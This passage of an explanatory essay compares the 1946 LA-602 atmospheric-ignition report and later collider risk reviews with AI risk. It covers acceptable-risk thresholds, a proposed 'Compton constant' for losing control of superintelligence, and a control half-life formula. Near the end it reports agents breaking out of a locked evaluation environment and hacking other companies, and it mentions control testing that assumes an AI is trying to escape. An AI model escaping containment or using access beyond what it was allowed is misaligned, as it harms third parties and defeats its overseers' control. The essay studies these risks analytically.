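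A defender of LA-602 can reply that the predicted yield for Bravo was off by a factor of about two to four. Heating the 57-metre sphere would have taken about 1.5 million times Trinity's energy, even if none of that energy went to waste, so an error of Bravo's size would have made no practical difference. Bravo's designers had also chosen their fuel because it burns well, whereas nitrogen is a very poor fuel.

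This is a good reply for Trinity but a weaker one for hydrogen bombs. In the 7-metre case, in which nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen, the energy required is only about 50 megatons. A bomb of 4–8 megatons falls short of that by a factor of 6 to 12, and Bravo's actual yield by a factor of just over 3. No real bomb could put all its energy into such a small volume of air, but Bravo's unexpectedly high yield still removed much of the calculated margin.

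### Why several barriers are better than one

LA-602 argues separately that a bomb could not heat enough air and that the heated air would not keep burning. Both arguments had to be wrong for the atmosphere to ignite, so safety did not depend on the size of the bomb alone.

Ord and colleagues recommend combining arguments in this way, because a second one can still hold if the first fails. If each had one chance in a hundred of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in ten thousand. The argument from the bomb's energy is also simpler. It relies on little more than the sphere's size and conservation of energy, whereas the safety factor depends on a long calculation of how electrons heat up and radiate.

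However, the two arguments in LA-602 are not fully independent. Both assume that air can burn only through the reactions the physicists had considered, which need temperatures of billions of degrees. An overlooked mechanism that worked at the much lower temperatures bombs reach could have invalidated both. In 1945, the main reason to doubt that one existed was the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion in air extremely rare at those lower temperatures, whatever the products.

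The physicists had good reason to rely on the argument for Trinity, even without a measured cross section, because the bomb was far too weak to heat enough air. Hydrogen bombs came closer to being able to, so the argument depended more on the safety factor. That made the Oak Ridge measurement much more important for the tests of the 1950s than it would have been for Trinity.

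## What do writers on AI risk take from the report, and does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI risk mostly treat LA-602 as an example for AI developers to follow. Some admire how openly the physicists stated their doubts. Others want developers to set a limit on acceptable risk, as Compton supposedly did, or to calculate the danger before they build. The history supports these lessons less well than the writers suggest. Those who ask for a calculation also assume that AI resembles the atmosphere closely enough for one to work.

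### Candour and secrecy

In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist known for arguing that AI could kill everyone, compared the report with a safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). This particle collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's suggestion that RHIC might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was impossible, but he raised the possibility of a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of quarks that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

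After the press covered the story, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quotes their conclusion that evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky thought everyone knew in advance what the review would conclude. He quoted its lead author, Robert Jaffe, as saying that no scientist who understood the physics had ever seen the slightest threat. LA-602, by contrast, seemed to him the work of curious people who followed the calculation and then admitted what they had not ruled out. He blamed the difference on public attitudes to risk. He argued that scientists who admit any doubt now endanger the funding of their whole field, so an honest assessment has to be secret and written only for other scientists.

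He got two details of LA-602 wrong. He says it does not begin by asserting a conclusion, but its abstract asserts one. He also quotes it as allowing a "distinct possibility" that air might burn in some other way, when the report's phrase is "distant probability". Even so, the two documents do end very differently. LA-602 calls for more work, whereas the collider panel saw no reason to delay.

The later history of the collider review also counts against secrecy. The panel used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to set upper limits on the risk. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the first version called limits as high as 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected, which he could not have done if the review had been classified, and the panel withdrew the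 phrase. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, also explains which assumptions about strangelets would invalidate the evidence from cosmic rays.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised other objections. One, who signed as Tyrrell, suggested that Teller and his colleagues were free to mention remaining risks because a military project would get its money anyway. The collider's physicists could not count on funding. This explanation fits the rest of the record better than secrecy does. Bethe admitted a remote chance of error even in his 1946 article for the public, and LA-602 came out a year after Trinity, too late for its doubts to delay the test. Tyrrell added that voters would have to pay for dangerous research without hearing about the danger, which seems harder to arrange than an open debate about acceptable risk.

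Another commenter, Hal Finney, pointed out that a secret assessment does not help society decide which risks to take. Secrecy also would not remove bias if the assessors wanted the project to go ahead. Finney thought LA-602 was free of this bias, but that is doubtful in the case of Teller, who co-wrote it and had championed the hydrogen bomb since 1942. Yudkowsky endorsed Finney's remark and narrowed his own claim to say that a classified analysis is better than none, other things being equal.

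Another comment described a rigorous analysis that was public from the start, a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make dangerous black holes. They showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Their argument did not rely on the theory that such black holes would evaporate.

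### How much risk is acceptable?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the three-in-a-million figure as one of several limits scientists have put on the risk of extinction. It compares these limits with researchers' estimates of the danger from AI, which date from 2023 or earlier.

| Figure | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | The most Compton would accept for the bomb | Buck's 1959 article |
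| 2 in 100 million | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Dar and colleagues |
| 1 in a quadrillion per year | Limit consistent with policy on radiation hazards | Kent |
| 2 in 100 | The most the computer scientist Scott Aaronson might accept for AI | AI Impacts |
| 5 to 10 in 100 | Median AI researcher's estimate of a catastrophe such as extinction | AI Impacts |

AI Impacts notes that the researchers' estimate exceeds all the limits, usually by many orders of magnitude. Their 5% estimate is about 17,000 times the risk Compton reportedly accepted.

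However, the collider figure is not really a limit on acceptable risk. It comes from Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, who reasoned from cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. The three physicists inferred that fewer than one collision in 10<sup>19</sup> could produce a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would cause about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, so over ten years the risk is below

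10<sup>-19</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10 = 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

The bound is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and the true risk may be zero. AI Impacts treats it as a level the physicists found acceptable because they called it "safe and stringent". The physicists also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent replied that this does not follow, and he is right, because the bound would allow one dangerous strangelet on average over that period.

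Kent converted such bounds into expected deaths by multiplying them by the world's population, then about six billion. A risk of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> comes to 120 expected deaths. The panel's most cautious revised bound, which Kent rounded to 10<sup>-5</sup>, comes to 60,000. AI Impacts mistakenly spells out 10<sup>-5</sup> as one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand. Kent argued that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people through, say, a radiation leak.

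He then asked what risk of catastrophe would be consistent with how governments already regulate radiation. Even on assumptions that tolerate a lot of risk and ignore future generations, he arrived at a limit of about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. With six billion people alive, that means one expected death roughly every 170,000 years. If future generations count, the limit falls to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year, according to AI Impacts.

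By Kent's standard, Compton's reported limit was far too lax, since it amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945. But it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that the bomb met a standard like 10<sup>-15</sup>, because the chance of an undetected mistake in the argument would be vastly greater than that. Kent concedes that it may be impossible to find arguments that justify enough confidence.

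The estimates for AI are personal judgements, based on neither physics nor a record of past accidents. This weakness matters less because the estimates are so far above Compton's limit. Two researchers who describe themselves as AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, which is still more than 3,000 times that limit. Compton also believed he was in a race with the Nazis. Someone who considers his limit reasonable, and takes even the optimists' estimate seriously, would need a strong reason to accept the risk from AI.

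Kent wanted society to agree on limits before a risky experiment, after a debate among experts with no stake in the experiment. This advice does not depend on any particular number. As he understood it, the US government approved RHIC based on the original review, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again after the panel withdrew its reassurance.

### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want a number like those in American safety standards, which limit fatal aircraft accidents and damage to nuclear reactor cores. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, has put the probability of losing control at about 90% and urged AI companies to calculate it themselves.

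The paper's own estimates come from simulated games in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones. It leaves an estimate for real superintelligence to future work with more realistic tests, so Tegmark's 90% is better read as his judgement than as a measurement. Other experts' estimates differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10–20%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible.

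They also consider what happens if the danger recurs. Suppose that humans face a probability p of losing control at regular intervals of length τ, and that any loss is permanent. The chance that they are still in control after a time t is then (1 − p)<sup>t/τ</sup>. This falls to one half after

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p),

which Engels and colleagues call the control half-life. For Tegmark's p = 0.9, it is

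τ × (−0.693) / (−2.303) ≈ 0.30τ.

Humans would therefore probably lose control on the first occasion. For Compton's figure, p = 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, the half-life is

τ × (−0.693) / (−0.000003) ≈ 231,000τ.

Humans would have an even chance of keeping control for 231,000 years if the danger arose once a year, but for only about 630 years if it arose every day. Repetition can make a small risk serious, and Engels and colleagues suggest that good policy might make the danger arise less often. Their formula assumes that p never changes, but p might rise as AI systems become more capable or fall as people learn to control them.

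The name "Compton constant" implies that Compton made such a calculation, but he probably did not. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the three-in-a-million figure, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal but also write that Compton's estimate led him to support the Trinity test.

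The number has also changed in retelling. Buck gave it as three in a million. At least one copy of Engels and colleagues' paper has 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or three in a hundred thousand, and press reports about the Compton constant gave it as one in three million. The largest of these is 90 times the smallest. The half-life formula gives about 23,000 intervals for the largest and about 2.1 million for the smallest. No calculation of the figure is known, so readers can check a quotation of it only against Buck's article.

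### Was Trinity a reckless gamble?

Some people who work on AI cite the episode as a warning. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

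Another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He said the bomb's makers thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested it anyway, and he feared that rivalry with China would lead to similar behaviour with AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises his warning that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

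An online reply objected that the physicists had ruled out the danger by calculation, and went through LA-602's argument to show this. The reply is more accurate about Trinity than Zhao was. The bomb was far too weak to heat enough air, so the physicists were not gambling in the way he suggested, although they had no measured cross section for nitrogen.

Castle Bravo would have been a better example for Zhao, since the United States tested that bomb during an arms race with the Soviet Union and a mistake by the bomb's designers did real harm.

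### How AI differs from air

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could rely on well-tested laws for how nuclei repel one another and how electrons radiate. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, as AI Impacts points out. They also have no experience of a system more capable than all humans.

LA-602 dealt with a single mechanism, fusion spreading through the air, whereas AI could cause a disaster in many ways. People might use it as a weapon, it might escape their control, or they might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. A calculation that ruled out one of these would not rule out the others.

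Because physicists had only one mechanism to analyze, they could also express the margin of safety as a number. Jaffe and colleagues suggest trusting theoretical arguments about quarks when they indicate a margin of many orders of magnitude. If the same rule applied to LA-602, the argument from the bomb's energy would meet it for Trinity, but the safety factor of 1.6 would not. Researchers cannot yet apply the rule to superintelligent AI because they have not agreed on a quantity whose margin they could state.

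Experiments are also less informative for AI. The nitrogen nuclei in the Oak Ridge cyclotron were the same as those in the air, so researchers could safely measure a few of them and apply the result to the whole atmosphere. Results from tests on today's AI systems may not apply to more capable ones. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system can also interfere with the test. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a locked environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into at least two other companies.

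The policy of exaggerating the danger is easier to apply to AI. Researchers can assume that an AI system is trying to escape and then test whether their safeguards would stop it. But LA-602 could use the size of a nucleus as a guide to how large the cross section might be. The ingenuity of a future AI system is much harder to estimate, so a test that looks pessimistic now may prove too easy.

### What to do without a full calculation

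Engels and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that "any progress at all" towards measuring the probability is valuable. LA-602 partly supports this, because its calculation showed which uncertain quantity most needed measuring. A rough model of AI oversight might be similarly useful, for instance by showing whether overseers improve as fast as the systems they oversee. But people may trust a weak number too much, as the collider panel did when it took comfort in a bound of 1 in 5,000.

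Another reply is that being unable to calculate a risk is a reason for caution. AI Impacts found that when scientists could not agree on how dangerous their research was, some usually called for a pause. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create deadly germs. The biologists complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines, which were later relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe.

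This is a closer precedent for AI than LA-602 in one respect, because the biologists had no theory that could settle the question. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible without data. But the biologists gave up little by waiting, and the National Institutes of Health could enforce the guidelines by making them a condition of funding.

AI companies face much stronger pressure to continue. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that no single company can realistically slow down alone, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China. A pause would also require a way to decide when to end it. The biologists could relax their rules as they gained experience with the organisms they had made, but experience with today's AI systems may reveal little about the more capable ones that people fear most.
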